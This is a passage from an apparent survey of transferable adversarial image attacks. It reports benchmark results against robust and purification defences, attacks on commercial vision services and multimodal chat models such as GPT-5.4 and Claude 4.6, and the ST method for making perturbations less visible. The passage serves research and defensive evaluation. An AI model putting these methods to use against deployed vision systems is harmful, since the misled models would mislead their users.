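Success rates also depend heavily on the budget. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on three other ordinary networks. They counted only images that every network classified correctly before the attack. OPS succeeded on an average of 71.9% of images with the usual budget of 16/255, but on only 14.3% with 4/255. None of the other six attacks they tried exceeded 9% with the smaller budget.

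Changing the surrogate can matter as much as changing the attack. With a budget of 16/255, plain PGD averaged 6.2% with the ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. With an adversarially trained Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, PGD averaged 78.5% on four ordinary networks, more than OPS achieved from the ResNet-50.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that such a large budget overstates transfer, because the perturbation may simply damage the picture. Not every perturbation of that size does so, since PGD on the ordinary surrogate had the same budget and rarely fooled other models. But perturbations computed on robust models could, because they may disrupt the visible shapes that all networks rely on. Whether to call that transfer or damage is partly a matter of definition, though a test on human viewers would help settle it.

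### Adversarially trained victims

The adversarially trained model in Wang and colleagues' benchmark gets about 40% of images wrong under most attacks, probably because of mistakes it also makes on unaltered images. The benchmark doesn't include the model's error rate on clean images, but Zhao and colleagues report this for their own adversarially trained networks, and it accounts for PGD's apparent success on them. One of these networks misclassified 22.2% of clean images and 22.1% of images altered by PGD. For another, which also filters noise out of its internal features, both figures were 18.6%.

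The lowest scores in Wang and colleagues' results, around 40%, are almost certainly also due to images the model misclassifies without any attack. If the error rate on clean images is about 39%, close to the lowest scores in the benchmark, and those images stay misclassified under attack, then an attack with a published score of s% has fooled (s − 39)/61 of the images the model classifies correctly without the attack.

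| Attack | Published success (%) | Estimated success on images the model would get right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 3 |
| BSR | 44.8 | 10 |
| MEF | 47.6 | 14 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 36 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 52 |

The correction makes most attacks look much weaker and widens the lead of OPS and DRA. Adversarial training therefore stops most transferred attacks, even with a budget of 16/255.

Adversarial training works less well when the perturbations used in training differ in kind from those used in the attack. Zhao and colleagues tested a network trained on perturbations limited in overall length rather than at each pixel. It misclassified 23.0% of clean images and 61.2% of images altered by PGD.

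A robust surrogate also makes the attacker's task easier. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, RFA, an attack that uses an adversarially trained surrogate, raised the first network's error rate from 22.2% to 62.0%, while no other attack raised it above 26%.

### Randomised smoothing and purification

Attack scores against the model protected by randomised smoothing have a similar floor. I-FGSM scores 26.2% and MI-FGSM 27.4%, so the model probably misclassifies about 26% of clean images. OPS and DRA score far above that.

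Purification defences try to clean an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. DiffPure adds random noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step. This is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation along with the added noise. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, DiffPure works well against simple attacks, with I-FGSM succeeding 8.7% of the time and MI-FGSM 13.3%, but OPS still succeeds 88.9% of the time.

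Zhao and colleagues had already found that some transferred attacks fool DiffPure, although its inventors had reported better white-box robustness than adversarial training. DiffPure misclassified only 8.3% of clean images, but RFA fooled it on 69.4% of images and CDA, which trains a network to produce perturbations directly, fooled it on 62.0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DiffPure removes fine-grained perturbations, which resemble the noise it adds, but leaves smoother ones in place.

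NRP, a purification network, had the opposite weakness. It was trained on perturbations more like CDA's, and CDA fooled it on only 3.9% of images. A momentum attack with finer-grained perturbations fooled it on 93.3%.

The translation-invariant method also supports this explanation. It blurs the gradient, which should make the perturbation smoother, and it scores 32.3% against DiffPure in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, well above MI-FGSM. OPS is harder to explain this way because it also scores 92.5% against NRP, and being too smooth or too fine for one defence can't be the only reason a perturbation gets past both.

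Wang, Zheng and colleagues showed that purifiers can also fail with a budget of 4/255. They ran PGD through a simplified diffusion purifier followed by a ResNet-50, averaging the gradient over five random runs at each step. They kept the same classifier but replaced the purifier with eight others, ranging from a blurring filter to DiffPure. The attack succeeded on about 79% of images on average, while purification alone caused errors on only about 7% of clean images. Against DiffPure, the success rate was 63.6%, compared with 6.0% for PGD computed on the classifier alone.

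The attacker in this test knew the exact classifier, so the attack had to transfer only across purifiers. Success would probably be lower against an unknown classifier. Even with this knowledge, the attack fooled DiffPure on only 7.4% of images when the surrogate purifier was a simple averaging filter.

### Do robust models share weaknesses?

Adversarial training makes each model harder to fool, but it may also make different models fail in similar ways. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested this on four adversarially trained classifiers, two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They computed adversarial examples on each classifier and tried them on the other three. The table compares the results with those for ordinary models, all with a budget of 4/255.

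| Surrogate and victim | PGD success (%) | OPS success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 to three other ordinary models | 2.8 | 14.3 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 to robust ResNet-50 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Robust model to a different robust model | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Robust model to itself (white-box) | 30.2 | 10.9 |

OPS transfers five times as often as PGD between ordinary models but has practically no advantage between robust ones. PGD transfers about twice as often between robust models as between ordinary ones, even though robust models are much harder to fool. Sharing an architecture made little difference, since almost no adversarial examples transferred from the ordinary ResNet-50 to the robust one.

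Wang, Zheng and colleagues give an explanation close to gradient alignment. For each pixel value, they recorded whether raising it would increase the model's loss, decrease it or have almost no effect. The maps were similar for different robust models, but had almost nothing in common when at least one of the two models was ordinary. If robust models are sensitive in the same places, an attacker doesn't need a special method to find weaknesses they share.

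The near-tie between PGD and OPS is weaker evidence than it looks, because OPS fooled its own robust surrogates only about a third as often as PGD did. Its random transformations may make it less effective on robust models, as *The Scissors Effect* found for resizing and padding. Comparing PGD's results with different surrogates is more convincing. With the same budget, PGD had almost no effect on the robust ResNet-50 when the surrogate was an ordinary model, but succeeded on about 7% of images when the surrogate was another robust model.

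Seven percent is still a low success rate, but shared weaknesses are a more serious problem for purifiers and perhaps for systems that answer questions about images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested such question-answering systems with three adversarially trained image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers for the language model. White-box attacks succeeded on about 13% of questions, and attacks transferred from one robust encoder to another succeeded on 6% to 12%. Attacks from an ordinary encoder almost never transferred to a robust one. All the encoders had the same architecture and fed the same language model, so this was an easy case for transfer.

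An attacker can therefore use a similarly trained public model as the surrogate, so keeping a robust model private protects it less than its owner might expect.

### Targeted attacks

Ordinary errors hardly ever count as successes for a targeted attack, because the wrong label would have to be the one the attacker chose out of 1,000. Wang and colleagues gave targeted attacks 300 steps instead of 10. The table below separates ordinary victims from defences and includes the surrogate only in the published average. HGD, a defence that puts a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, has its own column because its results differ so much from those of the other four defences.

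| Targeted attack | Published average (%) | Seven ordinary victims (%) | HGD (%) | Four other defences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 56.6 | 77.6 | 86.8 | 1.5 |
| Everywhere | 41.3 | 54.0 | 56.3 | 0.6 |
| OPS | 37.7 | 23.7 | 70.0 | 42.4 |
| BSR | 23.6 | 27.0 | 17.7 | 0.1 |

In Wang and colleagues' table, L2T has a higher average than the Everywhere attack and does at least as well on each of the 13 models. They nevertheless name Everywhere, which aims for the chosen label in many small regions of the image at once, as the best of the attacks that transform the input. The four transformation attacks designed for targeted use average 20.7% and the five designed for untargeted use average 31.9%, although Wang and colleagues write that the targeted designs generally do better.

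Including the surrogate model in the average distorts targeted success rates even more than untargeted ones. The Self-Universality attack has a published average of 10.8%, but it succeeds on 100% of images against the surrogate and only 3.4% against the other 12 models.

Apart from OPS, every attack in the table scores below 3% against each of the four other defences. Against the adversarially trained model, L2T and Everywhere both score 0.2%. This is further evidence that the 40% floor for untargeted attacks consists of ordinary mistakes.

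OPS scores 45.2% against the adversarially trained model, 36.3% against randomised smoothing, 48.8% against NRP and 39.1% against DiffPure. Wang and colleagues write that all these attacks have limited success against defences, and do not discuss this exception. The result is strange because OPS does worse on every ordinary victim than on the adversarially trained model. Its heavy noise and random transformations may leave only large, visible features of the chosen class, which robust models respond to more than ordinary ones do. This is a guess until someone repeats the test and looks at the perturbations.

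Wang, Zheng and colleagues partially checked this by also running OPS as a targeted attack from an ordinary ResNet-50. With a budget of 16/255, its success rate averaged 11.7% on three ordinary networks, and none of the other six attacks exceeded 2%. With 4/255, OPS averaged 0.3% and the others never succeeded. They did not test L2T or run targeted OPS on robust models, so only one set of experiments supports OPS's high scores against defences.

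## Do transferred attacks work on commercial systems?

In laboratory tests, the surrogate model usually has the same labels as the victim model, and often the same training images, but an attacker who targets a commercial service usually knows neither its training data nor its architecture. The service may also shrink, crop or compress an image before passing it to the model, which can erase a fine-grained perturbation. For example, halving an image's width and height can replace each block of four pixels with their average, so if the attack raised two of the pixels by 16 brightness levels and lowered the other two by 16, the changes would cancel out.

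Commercial services also use their own labels. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu et al., 2022) gives the example of a baseball photograph that Amazon's Rekognition labelled "sports" (91.7% confidence), "sphere" (86.7%) and "baseball" (78.9%). All three labels are reasonable, but a test that compared only the top one with the ImageNet label would record an error. An attack's success rate therefore depends on what researchers count as a mistake. Companies also update their models, so a success rate applies only to the version tested.

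### Early tests on image-labelling services

Papernot, Jha and colleagues had to query the remote model they were attacking to build a surrogate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, used existing ImageNet networks instead. They sent 100 photographs to the tagging service Clarifai and judged its labels correct. They then sent 400 adversarial images, 200 untargeted and 200 targeted. They generated half of each group with VGG-16 alone and the other half with an ensemble of four networks.

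Most of the untargeted images fooled Clarifai. Of the targeted images, 57% of those made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on the ensemble received labels unrelated to the true one. Only 2% of the VGG-16 images and 18% of the ensemble images received labels close to the attacker's target. Clarifai returned "sea seal" and "ocean" for a picture of a pug whose target was "sea lion".

Liu, Chen and colleagues judged these matches subjectively, and their perturbations were large. The root-mean-square change per pixel value was about 24 brightness levels for the VGG-16 images and 31 for the ensemble images. Attacks now usually change each value by at most 16 levels, which also limits the root-mean-square change to 16. Random noise of about 24 levels made their laboratory networks misclassify 14% to 33% of images, so distortion alone probably explains some of Clarifai's errors, but it doesn't explain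 why the ensemble images so often produced labels close to the chosen one.

Mao and colleagues ran a much larger study on four cloud services, testing object recognition on ten ImageNet classes and the classification of faces as male or female. They combined different surrogates, training methods and nine attacks into 180 settings and applied each to 200 photographs, producing 36,000 adversarial images per task. For the object task, they listed by hand which of each service's labels were acceptable for each class, and ignored labels below a confidence threshold of 10% or 50%, depending on the service. They counted an image as misclassified if no acceptable label remained, even if the service would also have mislabelled the original photograph.

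They also tried a method that uses no gradients. It randomly moves each pixel value up or down by about 25 levels, and generates up to 1,000 such patterns until one fools the surrogate. The table shows the results for objects.

| Service | Misclassified, average over attacks (%) | Surrogate's wrong label returned, average over attacks (%) | Misclassified with random patterns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
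| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2 | 10.0 | 39.1 |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3 | 2.9 | 36.7 |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1 | 3.8 | 16.5 |
| Aliyun (Alibaba) | 6.4 | 9.7 | 25.4 |

The averages include attacks that keep the perturbation as small as possible, which puts them at a disadvantage. But the random patterns also beat many attacks that could change each pixel by up to the same amount. Many of the services' errors may therefore come from damage to the picture rather than from weaknesses they share with the surrogate. Consistent with this, the misclassification rate correlated more strongly with the perturbation's overall length (above 0.8) than with the largest change to any pixel (at most 0.41).

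Several laboratory findings did not hold on these services. No surrogate architecture was consistently best, although an earlier study had favoured VGG networks. Simpler surrogates were not always better. Attacks made with VGG-16 caused about 8 percentage points more errors than those made with the shallower VGG-11 and VGG-13 or the deeper VGG-19, and the depth of a ResNet surrogate made no clear difference on objects. Demontis and colleagues measured complexity by how much the loss varies, not by the number of layers, so these results don't refute their finding.

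FGSM caused about 7 points more errors than PGD, similar to its lead over I-FGSM in the laboratory benchmark. None of the nine attacks used momentum or transformed inputs, so we can learn little from the study about what stronger attacks could do.

### CLIP as a public surrogate

CLIP is a publicly available model with an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar lists of numbers. It can classify pictures using any labels the user writes as phrases, by picking the phrase whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. An attacker can therefore write out the victim model's labels and use CLIP as the surrogate without training a new classifier.

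Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, did this in May 2025 with an attack called UnivIntruder. It computes a single perturbation for all images, which is meant to make any of them look like one chosen class. With E_I and E_T as the image and text encoders, the attack raises

$$\cos\big(E_I(x+\delta) - E_I(x),\;\; E_T(\text{target}) - E_T(\text{original})\big)$$

relative to the same quantity for every other label. The cosine measures whether the perturbation moves the picture in the same direction as replacing the original label with the target moves the text. Subtracting the clean image's numbers removes peculiarities of the attacker's own pictures, such as a blue tint that they all share.

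An attack needs more than a public surrogate to succeed. On ordinary ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 32/255, UnivIntruder reached the target on 69.7% of images on average, while three earlier attacks reached it on 9% to 28% with the same CLIP surrogate. UnivIntruder also randomly rotates, shifts, rescales and partly covers the images while computing the perturbation. Without these transformations, its success fell below 12% on each of the four types of victim tested. Obscuring the victim's labels, for example by replacing "airplane" with "jet-powered aircraft", lowered its success by less than 5 points.

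For the commercial tests, Xu and colleagues reduced the budget to 16/255 and submitted 100 altered photographs, all aimed at "hen". They asked three chat models to classify each picture and sorted the answers by hand:

| Content of the answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a hen | 52 | 34 | 16 |
| The original object and a hen | 28 | 30 | 38 |
| Both, with the hen as an unnatural transparent layer | 0 | 10 | 24 |
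| Only the original object | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| Something else | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The published success rates of 80%, 64% and 54% are the sums of the first two rows. The first row alone, at 52%, 34% and 16%, better measures how often the model misnamed the picture. Four earlier attacks scored between 1% and 11% on these models, so even the stricter count is an improvement. But all the images had the same target class, and other classes may be harder to reach.

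The same images led four image-search services to return hens or related results in 53% of cases on Google and up to 84% on Baidu. These figures include results showing objects that only resemble the target or belong to a similar category.

### Tests on multimodal chat models in 2026

More recent attacks slightly alter a source photograph to try to make a chat model describe the scene in an unrelated target photograph instead. The chat model describes both the altered source and the target, and a language model scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1.

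*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent commercial models in September 2026 and counted a score above 0.5 as success. It used three public CLIP models as surrogates and didn't query the commercial models while computing the perturbations. The method, O-Attack, compares images in several late layers of each surrogate instead of only the last, and randomly disables parts of the surrogates at each step. A penalty term favours perturbations that affect all the surrogates similarly. O-Attack uses CLIP's internal layers but changes only pixels, so it is still an input-space attack.

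With a budget of 16/255, O-Attack succeeded on an average of 77.1% of images across ten models, from 62.3% for MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for Grok 4.3. Keeping a model's parameters private offered no visible protection, since the average was 81% for GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3, whose parameters are private, and 77% for four models with public parameters. On six of these ten models, average success fell from 81.4% to 47.7% when the budget was halved to 8/255.

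The altered pictures also reduced six commercial models' average accuracy on specific questions about the source picture from 60.7% to 16.1%. More reasoning did not reliably prevent the attacks, as O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) tested an attack called VISTA on 100 pairs of pictures. One version, which doesn't query the victim, uses the open model Qwen3-VL to find which parts of a picture most affect its description, and concentrates the perturbation there. The study set the success threshold at 0.3 instead of 0.5. Both studies also tested M-Attack and FOA-Attack, two earlier methods that align the source with a target picture inside public image encoders.

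| Study and victim | M-Attack (%) | FOA-Attack (%) | The study's own attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 35.0 | 77.2 |
| Nie and colleagues, Claude 4.6 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 81.6 |
| Nie and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 | 38.2 | 48.3 | 80.9 |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, GPT-5 | 96 | 92 | 93 |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 20 | 64 |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81 | 84 | 81 |

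The lower threshold probably explains part of the high scores on GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. But a lower threshold can only raise success rates, so it can't explain why M-Attack did so much worse on Claude in the second study. The exact model version or the way each team ran the attack must matter a great deal, so it is too early to claim that one company's models are more robust than another's.

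The threshold of 0.3 is also generous. By that standard, VISTA succeeded on 93% of pictures against GPT-5 without querying it, but only 35% of the resulting descriptions matched at least two of three keywords for the target, and 19% matched all three. Still, the scores aren't due to chance, since one of the weaker attacks never exceeded 2% on any of the three models under the same rule, and human judges agreed with the automatic verdict on 93.7% of 300 samples.

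*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports success rates of about 67% to 68% on Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o for attacks that aim to cause any wrong description of a picture. These rates don't measure the same thing as rates for attacks that must produce a specific description. An attack counts as successful when CLIP's similarity between the picture and the caption falls below a threshold, so a vague but correct caption might also count as a success.

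Simple attacks may still work less well on commercial models than on open ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found direct transfer less effective on commercial models, so it tested them only with attacks that combined several surrogates and varied inputs. In Nie and colleagues' results, M-Attack averaged 36.2% on the ten commercial models and 49.1% on 14 other widely used models. The gap was smaller for O-Attack, which averaged 77.1% on the commercial models and 81.7% on the others.

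The attacked models may not always be making a mistake. The altered picture may actually contain a faint second image, which the chat model weights far more heavily than a person would. When Nie and colleagues amplified O-Attack's perturbations, outlines of the target scene became visible. GPT-4o's descriptions of a transparent hen suggest something similar for UnivIntruder.

### Estimating the risk of transfer

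A company that wants to know how vulnerable its model is can't test every surrogate an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, proposed in November 2025 to test a small but varied set. They choose the surrogates by centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. In its linear form, it is

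$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where each row of X and Y is one network's representation of the same input, after subtracting the average of each column, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating a network's internal coordinates doesn't change it, because CKA compares which inputs each network represents as similar and not the individual coordinates.

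Cox and Bunzel recommend at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more. At least one should have a CKA of about 0.55 or higher with the company's model, and at least one about 0.35 or lower. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another. Similar surrogates should reveal the weaknesses most likely to transfer, and dissimilar ones may reveal others. The tester attacks the model from each surrogate, then fits a formula to the results (regression) to estimate the overall risk. Cox and Bunzel report no experiment testing the accuracy of this estimate.

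Such a test can show that a particular attack works. It can also put an upper bound on how often that attack succeeds on similar images. If the attack fails on all of 300 randomly chosen pictures, the tester can be about 95% confident that its true success rate is below 1%. The test can't rule out that a different attack would succeed more often. On the ten commercial models, O-Attack succeeded more than twice as often as M-Attack with the same three surrogates, so a tester who tried only M-Attack would have badly underestimated the risk.

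A single similarity score may also be too crude to predict transfer. On the object task, Mao and colleagues found that starting from a pretrained surrogate slightly reduced ordinary errors on cloud services but increased the share of images that received the surrogate's wrong label. If one measure of similarity determined transfer, both rates should have moved in the same direction. CKA is also computed on ordinary images, so it may not reflect how two networks respond to perturbed ones.

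The recommended thresholds come from convolutional networks, so a company with a multimodal chat model would have to find its own. It would also have to repeat the test whenever it updates the model or researchers publish a stronger attack.

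## How visible are transferable image attacks, and what makes them less visible?

Most of the attacks described so far are allowed to change each pixel value by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. Visibility also depends on how many pixels reach this limit and whether neighbouring pixels change together, neither of which the limit controls.

### Measures of visible change

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the overall size of a perturbation. It depends on the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes to all pixel values:

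$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. An attack that moves every pixel value by the full 16 levels has an MSE of 256 and a PSNR of 24.0. An attack within the same budget whose typical (root-mean-square) change is 10 levels has a PSNR of 28.1.

PSNR ignores where the changes are. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small matching windows of the two images, and equals 1 if they are identical. When a perturbation leaves a window's average brightness unchanged, SSIM reduces to

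$$\frac{2\sigma_{xy} + c}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c}$$

where σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances of brightness in the original and altered windows, σₓᵧ is their covariance, and c is a constant, about 58.5 for ordinary images. Suppose an attack raises half the pixels by 16 levels and lowers the other half by 16, in a pattern unrelated to the picture. In a patch of sky whose brightness has a standard deviation of 2 levels, SSIM falls to 0.21. In foliage with a standard deviation of 50 levels, it is still 0.95. PSNR is 24.0 in both cases.

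Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a trained network and adds up the weighted differences between the activations they produce. Its designers fitted the weights to human judgements of similarity. A score of zero means no difference. Since LPIPS is a neural network, an attacker can also fool it.

All three measures require the original image, which a viewer may never have seen. The natural image quality evaluator (NIQE) needs only the altered image. It measures how far the image's local statistics are from those of undistorted photographs, so lower scores are better. An image that differs greatly from the original may therefore still score well if it looks natural.

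### What people notice

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu and colleagues showed people images from 20 attacks. Ten of the attacks produce adversarial examples, and those that need a perturbation budget used 8 levels. The other ten are backdoor attacks, which train or modify a model so that it responds to a trigger such as a small patch. The participants were computer science students at three institutions, and each questionnaire contained 20 images or pairs of images. Liu and colleagues had also tried paid online workers, but the workers' answers were almost random.

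| What the participants saw | Attacked images flagged (%) | Clean images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each image beside its original | 75.9 | 5.2 |
| Each image alone, after three clean examples from the same dataset | 62.2 | 12.5 |
| Each image alone, with no examples | 67.9 | 23.7 |

People caught more attacks without the clean examples, and Liu and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity with a dataset doesn't make people easier to fool. But without the examples, people also wrongly flagged almost twice as many clean images. The gap between the rates of correct and false flags shrank from about 50 percentage points to 44, so people were more suspicious but no better at telling attacked images from clean ones.

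The adversarial examples made of fine noise were harder to spot than most backdoor triggers, but participants still noticed them 62.0% of the time when shown the original alongside and 49.4% of the time after seeing clean examples. Liu and colleagues conclude that a budget of 8 levels is too large to go unnoticed. Transfer attacks usually use twice that. These rates may overstate how often people would notice the noise in ordinary photographs, because several of the datasets contain tiny images that the questionnaire enlarged, making each altered pixel easier to see. Noise was less noticeable in the larger and more detailed ImageNet pictures.

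Seeing the original image helps people notice an attack most when the attack changes the whole picture in a natural-looking way. One backdoor attack applied an Instagram-style colour filter. Participants noticed the filter 98.6% of the time when they could compare the image with the original, but only 33% to 39% of the time when they couldn't.

Liu and colleagues also compared the detection rates with 24 numerical measures. The table gives the absolute value of the rank correlation for four of them. A value of 1 would mean that the measure ranks the attacks exactly as the participants did.

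| Measure | Beside the original, all attacks | No original or examples, all attacks | No original or examples, noise-like attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

For noise-like attacks, the largest change to any pixel, which is what a budget limits, barely predicted what people noticed. This is partly because many of these attacks had the same budget, so their largest changes hardly differed. But the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, shows that this isn't the only reason. Adjusted for image size, its largest change was slightly bigger than FGSM's, but its average change was only about 1.2 levels, compared with 7.6 for FGSM. Participants noticed it less than 30% of the time, even when they saw it beside the original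 image.

The Carlini–Wagner attack is no model for an attacker who relies on transfer, because minimal perturbations transfer poorly.

### The apparent trade-off

Zhao and colleagues compared the visibility of 23 transfer attacks and PGD, all with a budget of 16/255 and mostly with a ResNet-50 surrogate. Almost all of the transfer attacks scored worse than PGD on the visual measures. The table shows some of these attacks. BIA, like CDA, trains a network to produce perturbations directly.

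| Attack | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | Success on Inception-v3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 43.6 |
| DIM | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 69.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 55.8 |
| RFA | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.226 | 81.1 |
| BIA | 24.6 | 0.537 | 0.400 | 88.2 |
| CDA | 24.2 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 97.8 |

RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, has one of the lowest PSNRs but the highest SSIM. Its perturbations are large but smooth, so they leave edges and textures mostly intact.

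To check these differences with human viewers, Zhao and colleagues altered ten photographs with all 24 attacks and formed 3,000 pairs of adversarial images. Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples chose the higher-quality image in each pair or called the two similar. They rated attacks like CDA and BIA worst and found that attacks of the same type tend to look alike. The students never compared an adversarial image with a clean one, so the study ranks the attacks by visual quality but doesn't show how often people would notice them. The ranking is also based on only ten photographs.

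Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks that transfer better may be easier for people to see, but their results for DIM don't fit this well. DIM matches PGD on all three visual measures in the table, and its success rate against Inception-v3 is 26 percentage points higher. MI-FGSM is both more visible than DIM and less successful. DIM was probably less visible because Zhao and colleagues ran it without momentum, and momentum makes perturbations larger. MI-FGSM uses momentum, and its PSNR corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 15 levels, compared with 10 for PGD.

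### Comparing attacks at equal success

Yang Dai and colleagues argue in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* that the trade-off between success rate and visibility comes from giving every attack the same perturbation budget. At 16/255, PGD's images look cleaner than those from stronger attacks, but its average success rate is only 32%. A stronger attack can reach 32% with a much smaller budget, which makes its perturbation less visible.

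They therefore ran each attack with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and plotted its success rate against each measure of visibility. One attack is better than another if it is less visible at the same success rate, or more successful at the same visibility. The best combinations that any attack achieves form a Pareto frontier. By this standard, the stronger attacks generally beat the weaker ones. To reach a success rate of about 50%, MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22/255, while a version of MEF whose step size for each pixel can only shrink needed 6/255.

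Zhao and colleagues' results, which Dai's team used as an example of the fixed-budget approach, support the same conclusion. Zhao's team also ran the attacks with a budget of 8/255. At that budget, DIM fooled Inception-v3 on 46.4% of images with an LPIPS of 0.062, while PGD at 16/255 fooled it on 43.6% with an LPIPS of 0.175. DIM at 8/255 also beat PGD at 16/255 on the two other convolutional victims, and was only half a percentage point behind on a vision transformer.

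The argument removes the trade-off between transfer and low visibility across different attacks, but each attack still has one. For example, an attacker who wants more transfer from OPS needs a larger and more visible perturbation. The success rates are also averages over eight models, including the surrogate. If PGD fools the surrogate nearly every time, its average of 32% means a success rate of only about 22% on the other seven.

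### A penalty on the largest change

Dai and colleagues also designed an addition to existing attacks, called ST, that makes their perturbations less visible. They noticed that strong attacks push many pixels to the limit, which causes coloured speckles and halos around edges. ST subtracts a penalty for the largest change from the attack's objective:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta,\, y) - \lambda \max_i |\delta_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

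This penalty is awkward to optimise directly, because at any moment it depends only on the pixel values with the largest change. ST replaces it with an equivalent expression:

$$\lambda \max_i |\delta_i| = \max_{v} \sum_i v_i \delta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |v_i| \le \lambda$$

The new variable v has one entry for each pixel value. Each entry acts as a force pulling that value back towards its original, and λ limits the total force. To make the sum as large as possible, v must put all of its force on the largest change, which gives back the original penalty. The algorithm approaches this gradually, updating the perturbation and the forces in turn:

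$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big(\delta_t + \alpha (u_t - v_t)\big), \qquad v_{t+1} = \mathrm{Shrink}_{\lambda}\big(v_t + \beta(2\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t)\big)$$

Here uₜ is the direction the original attack computes, for example with momentum or random transformations, and α and β are step sizes. Clip enforces the budget and the valid range of pixel values. The expression 2δₜ₊₁ − δₜ estimates the next perturbation, so the opposing force on a pixel grows as the pixel keeps moving away from its original value.

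Shrink acts only when the total force exceeds λ. It then reduces the size of every force by the same amount, stopping at zero, so that the total equals λ. For example, if three pixels have forces of 5, 3 and 1 and λ is 5, it subtracts 1.5 from the first two and sets the third to zero, leaving 3.5, 1.5 and 0. This concentrates the remaining force on the pixels where it was strongest.

ST needs no extra gradients and no model of human vision. With a budget of 16/255 and a ResNet-50 surrogate, it improved LPIPS by 17% and NIQE by 14% on average across seven attacks. The success rate rose slightly for six of them and fell by less than half a point for OPS. The table shows five of the seven attacks, with the original figure before each arrow and the figure with ST after it.

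| Attack | Success, surrogate included (%) | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0 → 32.3 | 0.155 → 0.128 | 8.29 → 6.69 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9 → 44.2 | 0.289 → 0.198 | 13.08 → 10.36 |
| DIM (with momentum) | 57.1 → 57.2 | 0.296 → 0.220 | 10.34 → 8.97 |
| MEF with shrinking steps | 81.2 → 83.0 | 0.214 → 0.199 | 7.08 → 6.65 |
| OPS | 96.1 → 95.7 | 0.293 → 0.257 | 6.75 → 5.76 |

The penalty usually doesn't reduce the largest change to a pixel, even though that is what it penalises. In most cases, at least one pixel still changes by the full 16 levels allowed. Dai and colleagues suggest that fewer pixels reach this limit, which would explain why the picture looks cleaner. They also tried penalising the perturbation's overall length or the sum of its absolute changes. For MI-FGSM, these penalties gave worse LPIPS scores (0.258 and 0.241, compared with 0.198 for the penalty on the largest change)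 but better NIQE scores.

The average gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because Dai and colleagues chose λ separately for each attack to get the best visual scores on the same 1,000 images they used for the final results. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, the average gains across three attacks were only 7% in LPIPS and 9% in NIQE. They didn't test ST on people, although the correlations in *Hide and Seek* suggest that a lower LPIPS makes noise harder to see.

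Switching from MI-FGSM to MEF with shrinking steps also reduced the required perturbation budget far more than adding the ST penalty did. To reach about 50% success, MI-FGSM needed 22/255 without ST and 20/255 with it, while MEF with shrinking steps needed 6/255 either way. ST may still improve how the image looks at a given budget.

### Averaging adversarial images

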